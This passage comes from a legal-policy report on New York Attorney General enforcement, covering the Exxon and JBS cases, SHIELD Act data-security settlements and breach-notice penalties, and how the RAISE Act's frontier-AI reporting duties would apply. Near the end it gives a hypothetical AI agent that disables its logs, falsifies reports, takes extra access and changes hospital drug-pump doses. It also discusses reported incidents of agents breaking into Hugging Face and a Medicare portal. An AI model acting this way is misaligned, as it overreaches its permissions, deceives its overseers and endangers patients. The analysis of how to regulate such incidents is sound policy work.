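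An official at the New York City Comptroller's office, which managed about $1 billion of Exxon stock, made no investment decisions and had not read the reports when they came out. A Wells Fargo analyst had praised Exxon's use of a proxy cost and believed it applied to project expenses. But he read the reports only about a year after publication and could not recall learning anything new from them. He rated the stock "outperform" throughout.

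The office's expert, Eli Bartov, presented an event study, which tests whether a share price moves unusually when news appears. If the reports had deceived investors, the price might have risen on publication and fallen when the truth came out. Bartov did not test for a rise, and Exxon's expert found none. Bartov identified three later falls, each after news of an investigation or lawsuit.

Only one of those falls met the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, a 2.14% drop in January 2016 after the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California was investigating Exxon. News of New York's own investigation two months earlier had produced no significant drop. Ostrager also pointed out that news of an investigation hurts a company's shares whether or not the company has done anything wrong.

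Bartov also argued that Exxon should have written down a facility in Mobile Bay by $320 million to $478 million in 2015. Ostrager rejected that too, and added that the amount was less than 1% of Exxon's market value.

A second expert, Peter Boukouzis, replaced the greenhouse gas costs in 27 of Exxon's internal models with the proxy cost. He admitted he did not understand some of the models, and a planner at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary showed that Boukouzis had doubled or tripled some of the results. At least 19 of the 27 models were not for making investment decisions. Even after his changes, the average return was 12.7%. His estimates of shareholder losses, which ranged from about $460 million to $1.6 billion, relied on Bartov's event study, so Ostrager rejected them as well.

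### An objection the office did not appeal

In a letter to a federal appeals court, the New York Attorney General's office (2020) argued that Ostrager had wrongly treated buying and selling shares as the only decisions that count. Pension funds that track an index cannot easily sell a stock, so they rely on voting and talking to management.

That is a good objection, because two groups of shareholders gave up a vote in return for the reports. But the office decided not to appeal. To win an appeal, it would also have had to overturn the finding that the reports were not misleading. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, though any company accused of misleading the public about a risk is likely to cite this one.

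Exxon had also accused the office of selective enforcement. Ostrager dismissed that defence before the trial as irrelevant to the merits, although he mentioned "politically motivated statements" by a former Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, in his judgment. An AI developer that blamed politics for a case against it would probably still have to defend its own statements.

### JBS and the difference between a goal and a promise

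James brought a similar case for consumers in February 2024 against the US arm of the meat company JBS. The company had advertised that it would reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, and she alleged that it had "no viable plan" to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Meatpacker JBS to Pay $1.1 Million to Settle New York Climate Suit* (2025). She sued under the General Business Law, so the question was how consumers would understand the net zero claim.

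In January 2025 a judge dismissed the complaint against JBS but gave the office 90 days to amend it. The judge accepted that promising results without a plan can be the basis of a fraud claim in New York (Mon and Rogers, 2025, *NY Court Stalls JBS Greenwashing Suit*). But JBS had taken some steps, including investing millions of dollars in preparation and issuing a $1 billion bond linked to its climate goals. Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million* reports that the judge also held that words such as "ambition" and "goal" are not specific promises. The office also needed a clearer basis for suing JBS in New York, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People v. JBS USA Food Co*.

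The office kept investigating, issuing a subpoena and twice agreeing with JBS to extend the deadlines, according to Mondaq's *New York AG Secures $1.1 Million Settlement With JBS Over Greenwashing*. In November 2025 the two sides signed an assurance of discontinuance, and JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million for a Cornell University farming programme. JBS also agreed to describe net zero as a "goal" rather than a "commitment" or "pledge", and to specify the steps behind any claim that it was taking real action, according to Food Dive.

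The office therefore got more from a dismissed complaint against JBS than from a full trial against Exxon. But the change in wording did not require JBS to cut its emissions any faster. A similar settlement with an AI developer might replace "we will test every model" with "we aim to test every model", which would be more accurate but a weaker promise to the public.

### Published thresholds and internal ones

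The nearest equivalent to Exxon's two costs would be a developer publishing one risk threshold and using another. Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores 50% or more on a test of skills useful for making a biological weapon. The safety team believes the test overstates the danger, so it uses 70% instead. The company then releases a model that scored 62%, without the stronger safeguards.

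If the company sold shares, the Martin Act would apply, and the office would have to prove that a reasonable investor would have cared about the difference. It might struggle, as it did with Exxon, especially if the share price did not move. Under the RAISE Act, the office could compare the framework's promise with the release. It would not need an investor, an event study or proof that anyone lost money. The 70% figure would help the office by explaining why the company ignored its published threshold.

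The RAISE Act also weakens two of Exxon's other arguments. Exxon published its reports voluntarily and could keep its criteria secret, but a large developer must describe its thresholds in detail and can redact only for reasons the Act lists. Ostrager discounted costs that Exxon might not face until 2030 or 2040. A developer's test score describes a model that already exists, so a court could not dismiss it as a distant forecast.

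Flexible wording would still make the case harder to prove. If the framework promised safeguards above 50% "where appropriate", the developer could argue that safeguards were not appropriate for this release. It might also have mentioned the 70% threshold in a sentence elsewhere in the framework. Ostrager accepted a brief reference to a second measure as enough for Exxon's investors, and the developer would ask the court to do the same.

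The parties might also disagree about which score to use. A model can score higher if testers allow it several attempts, give it search tools or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The company might say that the 50% threshold applied only to a single attempt without tools, on which the model scored 44%. The office's expert would have to understand the company's method well enough to show which test conditions the framework's threshold covered. Boukouzis's evidence failed partly because he applied the published figure to models that Exxon had built for other purposes.

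If the office also sued over a false statement, such as an announcement that the model was below the company's threshold, it would again have to prove materiality, though perhaps not materiality to an investor. A score on the wrong side of a threshold that triggers safeguards looks important by almost any test, but a rounding error in a score of 20% does not.

Good faith would matter more under the RAISE Act than it did in Exxon's trial, because the Martin Act does not exempt honest mistakes. Credible testimony like that of Exxon's employees could satisfy the good-faith half of the RAISE Act's exemption. But Exxon repeated the phrase "where appropriate" in later reports. A developer that repeated such wording after an internal note like the one from May 2014 would find it hard to claim it had not known how readers understood it.

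The office sued Exxon more than four and a half years after the March 2014 reports, but the deadline for seeking RAISE Act penalties is probably three years. In a similarly complex case, the office would also have to file sooner or get the company to agree to extend the deadline.

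## How does the office decide whether security safeguards were reasonable?

The case against Exxon failed partly because the office could not prove what investors had understood from the company's reports. A SHIELD Act rule, section 899-bb of the General Business Law, avoids this problem by requiring companies to protect New Yorkers' private data with "reasonable safeguards", whatever they have told the public about their security. The dispute is then over what counts as "reasonable".

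### What the section requires

According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 899-BB*, the rule applies to any person or business that owns or licenses computerised data containing a New York resident's private information. That includes, for example, a name together with a Social Security number, or an email address together with its password. A company can comply by running a security programme with three kinds of safeguard:

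- Administrative safeguards are about people and planning. The company puts someone in charge, identifies foreseeable risks, checks whether its controls are good enough, trains its staff, and chooses service providers that can protect the data and binds them by contract to do so.
- Technical safeguards include assessing the risks in networks and software, detecting and responding to attacks, and regularly testing the main controls.
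- Physical safeguards include preventing intrusions and erasing data within a reasonable time once the business no longer needs it.

The section does not mention passwords, encryption or multifactor authentication. Each kind of safeguard it lists must be "reasonable", so a company cannot be sure it has complied just by working through the list.

A small business has more leeway because its safeguards need only suit its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data it collects. A business is small if it has fewer than 50 employees, or less than $3 million in revenue in each of the past three years, or less than $5 million in assets. Any one of these is enough, so an AI start-up with 40 employees and $200 million in cash would qualify. It would still need stronger safeguards than a corner shop if it stored the private conversations of a million users.

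The section also treats a company as compliant if it is subject to certain other data security rules and obeys them. These include the federal rules for financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, and Part 500, DFS's cybersecurity regulation for the companies it licenses. A hospital that neglected HIPAA's security requirements would lose this protection, and the office could sue it under section 899-bb.

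DFS can also act alone under Part 500. In April 2026 it announced a $2.25 million settlement with the insurer Delta Dental, as described in Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS*. Attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's file transfer software. DFS faulted Delta Dental for failures within its own control, such as lengthening the software's default period for keeping files and having no adequate written plan for responding to an incident.

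A company that violates section 899-bb also violates section 349, so the office does not have to prove deception. It can seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Customers cannot sue under section 899-bb. The duty applies even if nobody steals any data, but the office's settlements have generally followed a breach, probably because it has few other ways to learn about weak security.

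### How "reasonable" gets its content

In April 2023 the office published a data security guide for businesses, drawing on its investigations of companies after breaches. Its recommendations include multifactor authentication, rules on password length and the encryption of sensitive information such as Social Security numbers, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York AG Releases Data Security Guidelines on Consumer Personal Information Protection* (2023). Akin Gump's *New York AG Releases Data Security Guide* (2023) notes that the recommendations are best practices rather than legal requirements.

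Lawyers nevertheless use the guide to interpret the law. Gesser, Liebermann and colleagues describe it as a supplement to the safeguards in the SHIELD Act in *The New York Attorney General Issues Guidance on Data Security Best Practices*. Warshaw Burstein's *Data Breach Liability in New York* also uses the office's guidance because the statute does not define "reasonable" precisely. A company that ignored the guide would not break any rule, but it would struggle to argue that it could not have known what the office expected.

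The genetic testing company 23andMe had that kind of warning. In 2022 the office had published advice on credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from one website on another. In October 2023, 23andMe announced that a credential stuffing attack had exposed customers' data. A more specific warning had come years earlier, when a breach at its partner MyHeritage exposed thousands of login details that customers used on both sites, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026).

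The office can also judge a company's safeguards by what the company does elsewhere. EyeMed already used multifactor authentication for its VPN, so it could hardly argue that doing the same for its email account was too burdensome.

The office also considers what other companies do. In October 2026 a pediatric health network and its information technology manager agreed to pay New York and Connecticut $2.7 million. The states claimed that both had failed to adopt "common" security measures before a 2024 breach (Grande, 2026, *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*).

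Finally, each settlement gives other companies an idea of what the office will ask for. An accounting firm that settled over data breaches had to encrypt personal information, keep an inventory of where it stored that information, limit employees' access and train all its staff, according to Accounting Today's *CPA firm settles with NY AG over data breaches*. These terms bind only that firm, but a lawyer advising another accounting firm would probably recommend the same measures.

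This process is somewhat circular. The office bases its guides on its own cases, and companies then settle on terms that resemble the guides, usually without a judge deciding whether the law requires them. This is less worrying because the office has mostly asked for ordinary measures that a competent security team would already recommend, rather than unusual or expensive ones.

### Six settlements

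The table draws on EyeMed's settlement and on announcements by the New York Attorney General's office. *Attorney General James Secures $500,000 from Capital Region Health Care Provider* (December 2025) covers the medical practice OrthopedicsNY and gives totals for several earlier cases. *Attorney General James Secures $18 Million From 23andMe* (July 2026) gives the details for 23andMe, and *Attorney General James Secures $2.25 Million from Capital Region Health Care Provider* gives those for Albany ENT & Allergy Services, another medical practice. *Attorney General James and Multistate Coalition Secure $5.1 Million from Illuminate Education* (2025) concerns a company that sells software to schools.

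| Company | Failure | People affected | Payment and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeMed | No multifactor authentication on an email account, weak password rule, poor logging, old messages left in the mailbox | 2.1 million, including 98,632 New Yorkers | $600,000 to New York; multifactor authentication, a year of logs, annual certificates for three years |
| Albany ENT | No reasonable safeguards; inadequate response to two cyberattacks | Over 200,000 New York patients | $500,000 in penalties; $2.25 million to be spent on its own security |
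| Eight car insurers | Poor protection of private information | Over 825,000 New Yorkers | $14.2 million in total |
| Illuminate Education | Basic safeguards missing | Millions of students in several states | $5.1 million to a group of states, including $1.7 million to New York |
| OrthopedicsNY | No multifactor authentication for remote access, unencrypted files, no regular risk assessments | About 656,000 patients and employees | $500,000 to New York; credit monitoring, encryption, network monitoring, annual risk assessments |
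| 23andMe | No multifactor authentication or check for stolen passwords, a spike in logins not investigated, known flaws not fixed | 6.9 million, including 305,245 New Yorkers | $18 million to a group of states, including over $705,000 to New York; new security terms for the buyer of the data |

The headline totals can be misleading. The insurers' $14.2 million may include money for DFS, which regulates them. In the 23andMe case, the states had $150 million in allowed claims but recovered only 12% of that because the company was bankrupt. Connecticut, which led the investigation, received $887,729 although the breach affected only 65,766 of its residents, so the states did not divide the money by the number of victims.

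New York also does not seem to charge a fixed amount per victim. OrthopedicsNY paid about 76 cents for each person affected, while EyeMed paid about $6 for each New Yorker affected and the eight insurers about $17. If a court had counted each affected New Yorker as one violation, EyeMed's maximum penalty would have been about $493 million, more than 800 times what it paid. The $5,000 maximum per violation is therefore a poor guide to what a company will pay. The settlement probably depends more on the company's finances and how badly it behaved.

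Albany ENT committed to spend more than four times its penalty on its own security. An AI developer might agree to a similar arrangement under the RAISE Act, such as paying for outside testing, which would do more for safety than a payment to the state.

The most common failure is a lack of multifactor authentication, which investigators found at EyeMed, OrthopedicsNY and 23andMe. Poor monitoring also recurs. 23andMe did not properly investigate a massive spike in login attempts, and it learned of the breach months after the stolen data became publicly available. Companies have also stored sensitive data in ways that make a breach worse. OrthopedicsNY left files unencrypted, and EyeMed kept six years of emails. The office has rarely had to argue about borderline cases because these companies lacked such basic protections.

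### What happens when a company fights

The office has sued over weak safeguards, but no court appears to have decided what "reasonable" means under section 899-bb in any of its cases.

In January 2024 the office sued Citibank in federal court over scammers who had broken into customers' accounts and wired their money away. The complaint alleged that Citibank advertised round-the-clock fraud detection but gave little scrutiny to suspicious activity, according to Judge Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025). Oetken dismissed the claim that the bank had violated the safeguards rule before anyone had examined the quality of its safeguards. He did so because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act overrode the state law where claims under both rested on the same conduct, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Scammers’ Latest Scheme Lands Citibank in Hot Water*.

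Oetken let some of the other claims continue and later allowed the bank to seek an early appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citibank Can Seek Early Appeal in New York Online Fraud Suit* (2025). The dismissal also shows a risk for AI cases. If Congress passes a law on a particular AI risk, a developer could argue that it overrides even a general state statute where the two cover the same conduct.

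The lawsuit against the insurers National General and Allstate may be a better test. Attackers stole the driver's licence numbers of more than 165,000 New Yorkers in two breaches in 2020 and 2021. The office alleges that after the first breach, National General did not notify the people affected or check whether the same kind of data was exposed elsewhere in its systems. A larger breach followed months later, according to *Attorney General James Sues National General and Allstate Insurance* (2025). The office is seeking penalties and an injunction. This may be one of its stronger cases on reasonableness, because a company that has just suffered a breach can hardly claim that it did not foresee another.

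Much of the insurers' case has concerned which court should hear it. The case moved to federal court in April 2025, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sent it back to state court that October because federal law did not create the state's claims, according to Law360's *The People of the State of New York v. National General Holdings* (2025). The office also alleged that National General had violated the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and two other federal laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Data Breach Fight With New York Returns to State Court*. If the office proved the Gramm-Leach-Bliley violation, the insurer would struggle to argue that it satisfied section 899-bb by complying with that act's rules.

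The office has had more success with a different theory in its case against Early Warning Services, which operates Zelle. The claims rely on Executive Law 63(12) and the consumer protection statutes. On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond denied nearly all of the company's motion to dismiss. She rejected its argument that it merely ran a payment network and was not responsible for other people's fraud, according to Mondaq's *New York Court Refuses To Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case*. She found that the office had plausibly alleged that the company knowingly created an environment conducive to fraud by failing to impose real consequences on users it knew to be scammers, according to the National Law Review's *New York Court Allows Peer-to-Peer Payment Fraud Lawsuit to Proceed*.

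The ruling only lets the case go ahead, and the office still has to prove its allegations. But if the theory survives, 63(12) could work as a limited safeguards duty for companies that section 899-bb does not cover. An AI developer that discovered people using its model to write phishing emails and left their accounts open might face a similar claim. The theory would be harder to apply to a risk such as biological weapons, where the danger to the public does not come from fraud.

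### Holding a developer to its own framework

Under the RAISE Act, the office will measure a large developer against its own frontier AI framework, because the March amendment dropped the duty to implement "appropriate safeguards". The Legislature's findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* still refer to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That is close to the idea behind the SHIELD Act, but the findings do not create an enforceable duty.

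Suppose two large developers want to stop thieves from copying their unreleased model weights. Developer A promises in its framework that two employees will approve every transfer of the weights, but an engineer once moves a copy between two secure servers with only one approval. Developer B promises in its framework that it "considers access controls as part of its security planning", and it lets 400 employees copy the weights without approval.

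Under the RAISE Act, A has departed from its framework and B probably has not. A reasonableness test like the SHIELD Act's would probably favor A, because its one missed approval was a minor lapse in a careful system, while B let 400 people copy its most sensitive asset. The RAISE Act therefore rewards vague frameworks, at least on this ground.

Some vague wording could still commit B to a reasonableness standard it did not mean to accept. If B had promised "appropriate access controls", the Attorney General could argue that its controls were not appropriate and ask the judge to decide by looking at what other developers do. The judge might instead decide that the word left the choice to the company, roughly as Justice Ostrager read Exxon's "where appropriate".

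There is a reasonable case for the Legislature's decision to rely on developers' own frameworks. The office can describe reasonable data security because companies have made the same few mistakes many times, but there is no comparable record for catastrophic AI risk. A developer can at least know in advance what its own framework requires.

But that argument is much weaker for the parts of AI safety that resemble ordinary security. Experts know a good deal about limiting access, keeping logs and detecting intruders, so the Legislature could have required reasonable protection for model weights without asking judges to settle scientific disputes. The final Act only requires a large developer to describe its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights and follow them.

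### What "compliant document" could add

The rule that a compliant framework must cover all ten subjects "in detail" is the best protection against vagueness. B's single sentence on access controls might violate that rule.

The office could give "in detail" a meaning much as it did for "reasonable". Large developers have to publish their frameworks, so the office's lawyers can compare them. If four developers specify who may copy their weights and how they log each copy, a fifth would have trouble explaining why it could not. The office could also publish a guide to what it expects in a framework, without waiting for an incident. The guide would not be binding, but it would give developers notice. DIGIT could go further by using its rulemaking power to specify the level of detail required.

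One of the ten subjects a developer has to describe is how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices" into its framework. This may be especially useful to the Attorney General, who can hold a developer to the contents of any particular security standard it names and commits to following. A developer could instead explain in detail why it has not adopted any, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that as compliant.

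However, a detailed framework can still describe poor security. Suppose Developer B rewrote its framework to state that 400 named employees may copy the weights, that nobody reviews the copies and that the company deletes the logs after a week. B would be following a detailed framework, so the Attorney General would probably have no claim under the RAISE Act, although customers, investors and journalists could see how weak the security was. Publicity may be enough to prevent something that blatant, but it is less likely to work for a biological weapons test with a flaw that only a specialist would notice.

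A settlement could require more than the Act does. OrthopedicsNY, for example, had to adopt multifactor authentication, which section 899-bb does not mention. If the office had a strong claim against a developer for a false statement or a late report, it could ask the developer to accept specific safeguards in a settlement. Companies settle data breach cases partly because lacking safeguards is itself illegal, so a developer with weak but lawful safeguards would have less reason to agree.

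### AI companies that hold personal data

Section 899-bb already applies to AI companies that hold New Yorkers' private information, regardless of revenue or computing power, including smaller frontier developers that do not face the RAISE Act's penalties. A chatbot company may hold its users' email addresses and passwords, and some users will paste tax forms or bank details into their conversations. If attackers stole that data, the office could ask the same questions it asked about EyeMed, including why the company had kept old conversations so long.

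The rule also affects AI companies indirectly, because a hospital or insurer that gives patient or customer records to an AI provider should choose one that can protect them and require that protection by contract.

An AI company might argue that complying with the RAISE Act also satisfies section 899-bb. That section treats a company as compliant if it obeys the data security rules of any state agency, or the statutes that the agency administers, and DFS administers the RAISE Act. The argument looks weak because the exemption is for data security requirements, and the RAISE Act does not require developers to protect personal data. Section 1424 of the Act also leaves duties under other laws in place.

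The larger gap is that model weights are not normally private information, so their theft would not put the developer in breach of the safeguards rule, even if its security was terrible. One possible exception is a model that has memorised personal details from its training data and can reproduce them. The office could argue that those weights contain private information and that the company must protect them. That argument is untested, and the developer would reply that nobody can read a Social Security number in a list of numbers. The argument would also cover only models that had memorised personal details, which has little to do with how dangerous they are.

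## What have late breach notices cost, and how would the RAISE Act's deadlines work?

The SHIELD Act also widened an existing duty, in section 899-aa of the General Business Law, to tell people when someone has gained access to their private data. Cases under this section are the Attorney General's office's most similar experience to enforcing the RAISE Act's incident reporting rule, because a company can break either rule by waiting too long to report.

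### Whom a company must tell, and how soon

A business that owns or licenses private information must notify every New Yorker whose data it reasonably believes an unauthorised person has accessed, according to the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025). It must also notify the Attorney General, the Department of State and the state police, as well as DFS if it is subject to DFS's cybersecurity regulation. If it must notify more than 5,000 New Yorkers, it must also notify the consumer reporting agencies.

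For years New York's breach notification law required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" but set no fixed deadline, as Workplace Privacy Report's *New York Enacts Immediate Updates to Breach Notification Law* (2025) explains. The Attorney General's office therefore had to argue what counted as unreasonable in each case. EyeMed began notifying people 89 days after it discovered its breach, and the office did not cite it for late notice.

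In December 2024 Governor Hochul signed an amendment that kept the old wording and added a deadline of 30 days after discovery of the breach. A company can wait longer if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation. The amendment took effect immediately, according to Inside Privacy. Under the new rule, EyeMed would have been 59 days late.

The penalty under the section is small. If a company knowingly or recklessly broke the rule, a court can impose the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 per missed notice, with the per-notice total capped at $250,000. A company reaches that cap at 12,500 missed notices, so the maximum is the same for failing to notify 4 million people. For an innocent delay, the office can seek an injunction and compensation for the losses of people who weren't notified. It can also use the other laws it enforces.

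### What companies have paid

Uber discovered in September 2014 that an outsider had accessed its drivers' names and licence numbers. It did not tell the drivers or the Attorney General until 26 February 2015, and it later paid $20,000 over the delay, according to Business Insurance. International Business Times reported that the Attorney General's office was already investigating Uber because a manager had looked up a reporter's rides without permission.

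Less than a year after that settlement, in November 2016, Uber learned of a much larger breach. It paid the intruders $100,000 to delete the data and did not notify customers and drivers until November 2017, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth. The payment also bought a non-disclosure agreement, according to *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement with Uber*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. All 50 states and the District of Columbia joined the $148 million settlement in 2018. New York's share was $5 million, according to WSHU's *Uber Agrees To $148 Million Settlement Over Data Breach* (2018).

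Other companies were slow to notify customers but were not accused of a cover-up on that scale. The online sock retailer Bombas found malicious code on its site in November 2014 but did not tell customers until May 2018, according to Willkie Compliance Concourse's *On-line retailer resolves data breach notification delay with New York authorities* (2019). At Dunkin' Brands, attackers began breaking into customers' accounts in early 2015, using passwords stolen elsewhere. The office sued in 2019, claiming that the company had ignored the attacks. Dunkin' settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing and agreed to notify customers, reset their passwords and refund money taken from their store cards, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

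National Amusements, a cinema operator, took more than a year to tell its employees about a 2022 breach, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Movie Theater Data Breach Leads to Settlement and Class Action Lawsuits* (2024). The accounting firm Wojeski discovered a ransomware attack in July 2023 and notified people in November 2024, according to Orrick (2025).

| Company and year of settlement | Time from discovery to notice | Payment | What else the case covered |
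|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | About 5 months (149 to 178 days) | $20,000 | Staff access to riders' data |
| Uber, 2018 | About 1 year | $148 million to all the states, including $5 million to New York | Payment to the hackers |
| Bombas, 2019 | About 3½ years (roughly 1,280 days) | $65,000 | Slow removal of the malicious code |
| Dunkin', 2020 | Up to about 5 years for the earliest attacks | $650,000 | Inadequate investigation and security |
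| National Amusements, 2024 | Over 1 year | $250,000 | Weak security |
| Wojeski, 2025 | About 16 months (459 to 518 days) | $60,000 | Weak security and a second breach |

The length of a delay does little to explain how much a company paid. Uber's second delay was less than a third as long as Bombas's, but Uber paid over 2,000 times as much, mainly because its breach affected tens of millions of people across every state and the company had tried to keep it secret. Companies paid $20,000 and $65,000 in cases where lateness was the main complaint and nobody alleged a cover-up.

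The limits in section 899-aa do not explain the payments well either. Justia's *2013 New York Consolidated Laws* (2013) shows an earlier maximum of $10 for each missed notice. Bombas notified 2,971 New Yorkers late, according to Mondaq's *Online Retailer Settles New York State Investigation Over Consumer Data Breach*, so at that rate it could have owed at most $29,710. It paid more than twice as much, probably because the settlement also resolved other complaints. National Amusements paid the current cap, which may be a coincidence. At $20 per late notice, the penalty for the more than 23,000 New York employees reported by Newsday would have exceeded $460,000 without the cap.

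All six breaches predate the 30-day limit, and the office does not appear to have announced a settlement based on it yet, possibly because cases take time. Its November 2026 settlement with Perry Johnson & Associates, which handles medical records, concerned a 2023 breach affecting 4.2 million New Yorkers. *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (Ledda, 2026) reports that the company's software recorded the intrusion but did not alert anyone, so the company learned of it only when the hackers contacted it two months later. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have started during those two months. Poor monitoring can therefore delay the duty to report, although it may breach the safeguards rule.

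New York also has some experience with a 72-hour deadline, through DFS's cybersecurity regulation. Delta Dental determined in July 2023 that a breach had affected consumer data but did not notify DFS until 15 December, according to Hunton. Its $2.25 million settlement covered other failures besides the late notice. DIGIT could learn from DFS, its parent department, how to police a short deadline, although only the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that misses a RAISE Act deadline.

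### What a frontier developer must report

The RAISE Act's deadlines apply only to four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

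The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold, although damage to other intangible property can, according to the New York State Senate's text.

### When the 72 hours start

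Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* requires a developer to report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of either determining that it occurred or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it did. The Act does not specify which deadline applies when the two differ.

The RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The Act does not require the developer to warn the people in danger. It is unclear whether this disclosure replaces the report to DIGIT, so a careful developer would make both.

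The report can be short. It has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can file an amended report later, so it would have little excuse for waiting until its investigation was finished.

Suppose a large developer uses an AI agent to maintain its own servers and some customers' systems, including those of a New York hospital.

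| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The agent switches off its activity logs, sends false reports that they are running, and gives itself access to other systems | None, because nobody at the company knows |
| Monday 8 March, 10:00 | An engineer notices missing logs and assumes a software fault | Probably none |
| Tuesday 9 March, 15:00 | The engineer finds the false reports and the extra access, and tells the safety team | The reasonable-belief clock probably starts, ending on Friday 12 March at 15:00 |
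| Monday 15 March, 11:00 | A committee decides that this was a critical safety incident | The determination clock starts, ending on Thursday 18 March at 11:00 |
| Wednesday 17 March, 09:00 | Investigators find that the agent has changed dose settings on the hospital's drug pumps | The 24-hour clock starts, ending on Thursday 18 March at 09:00 |
| Thursday 18 March, 10:00 | The company reports to DIGIT and, for the first time, to the police | The police disclosure is an hour late; the parties dispute whether the DIGIT report is late |

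The company would argue that it reported to DIGIT an hour before the deadline, while the Attorney General would argue that the report was almost six days late.

The office probably has the better argument. The Legislature's findings describe timely reporting as "essential", and the company's reading would let a developer extend its deadline by postponing a meeting. The company could reply that the office's reading makes the determination clock almost redundant, because a developer that has determined that an incident occurred usually already has the facts to believe it. A court might also ask whose knowledge counts. If the engineer had kept the discovery to himself until 15 March, the company could argue that it did not learn the facts until then, although courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer.

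DIGIT might not notice that a report is late. The Act requires the report to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer found out, and a gap of 17 days between the incident and the report is lawful if nobody knew about the incident. DIGIT could add the second date to its form. Without it, the Attorney General would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove that the report was late. Outsiders could not help much either, since the reports are exempt from public records requests.

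### What a late report could cost

If the Attorney General proved that the report to DIGIT was late, the penalty could reach $1 million for a first violation, four times the cap in section 899-aa. The office would not have to prove that the delay was knowing or reckless. But the penalty for a late report does not grow by the day. Once a developer had missed the deadline, its main financial reason to report soon would be that a judge might consider a longer delay more severe.

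The RAISE Act lacks section 899-aa's protections against concealment. Under section 899-aa, the Attorney General has three years to sue after learning of a violation or receiving the company's notice, whichever comes first. The suit must also be filed within six years of the breach's discovery, unless the company took steps to hide the breach. Under the RAISE Act, if the usual three-year period for statutory penalties runs from the missed deadline, a developer could hide an incident until the period expired. The Attorney General might persuade a court that a company should not benefit from its own concealment, or sue under Executive Law 63(12), which allows six years.

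Section 899-aa also has stricter rules than the RAISE Act for decisions not to notify. If an authorised person exposes data by accident and the company reasonably decides that misuse is unlikely, it need not notify the people affected, but it must keep a written record of the decision for five years. If the exposure affected more than 500 New Yorkers, the company must also send the decision to the Attorney General within ten days. An AI developer that decides an event falls outside the RAISE Act's definition does not have to record its reasons or send them to anyone.

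### Would two incidents from 2026 have qualified?

In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it on 10 September. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so New York's deadlines did not apply to either event.

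Neither event appears to have killed or injured anyone, which rules out the categories for unauthorised access to weights and loss of control. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk is harder to rule out, because a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight can create such a risk. The definition sets no minimum for the resulting harm, so the office could argue that limited damage is enough if the attack could foreseeably have become a catastrophe. But a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage does not ordinarily materialise until harm on that scale occurs. A court would probably take this narrower view, which would exclude both events.

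The Hugging Face intrusion has a better chance of qualifying under the remaining category, deception. OpenAI could point out that the agents were being tested, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a cybersecurity test has a different purpose. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has exceeded its limits, but it has deceived its developer only if it also hid or misrepresented what it was doing.

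The office would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act does not specify a baseline for the increase, but one sensible choice would be the developer's most recent published assessment. If a developer had reported that its agents could not attack outside systems from a test environment, an incident showing that they could would look like an increase. If the developer had already disclosed that ability, it could argue that the incident revealed nothing new.

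The Medicare access would probably not qualify unless the system had concealed its activity from OpenAI. If it did qualify, the months before August would not count against the company, since it did not know. Even if OpenAI learned the relevant facts on 31 August, the 72 hours would have ended on 3 September, a week before it reported the access. California gives developers 15 days, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to Alston & Bird. OpenAI's 10 September report would have met that 15-day deadline only if the company had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. A developer covered by both laws will probably have to meet New York's shorter deadline.

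Both events would have been more likely to qualify under the December 2025 text of the RAISE Act. According to Alston & Bird's summary, the reportable events in that version included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of controls. Developers had to report these if they increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

Under the final Act, a company in Hugging Face's position could still report such an event to DIGIT, though DIGIT would not have to review the report. The Act requires the developer's framework to explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer could go further and commit in its framework to telling DIGIT about any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. If it then did not report such an event, the Attorney General could sue it for departing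 from its framework.

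## What have New York's lawsuits against Meta achieved?

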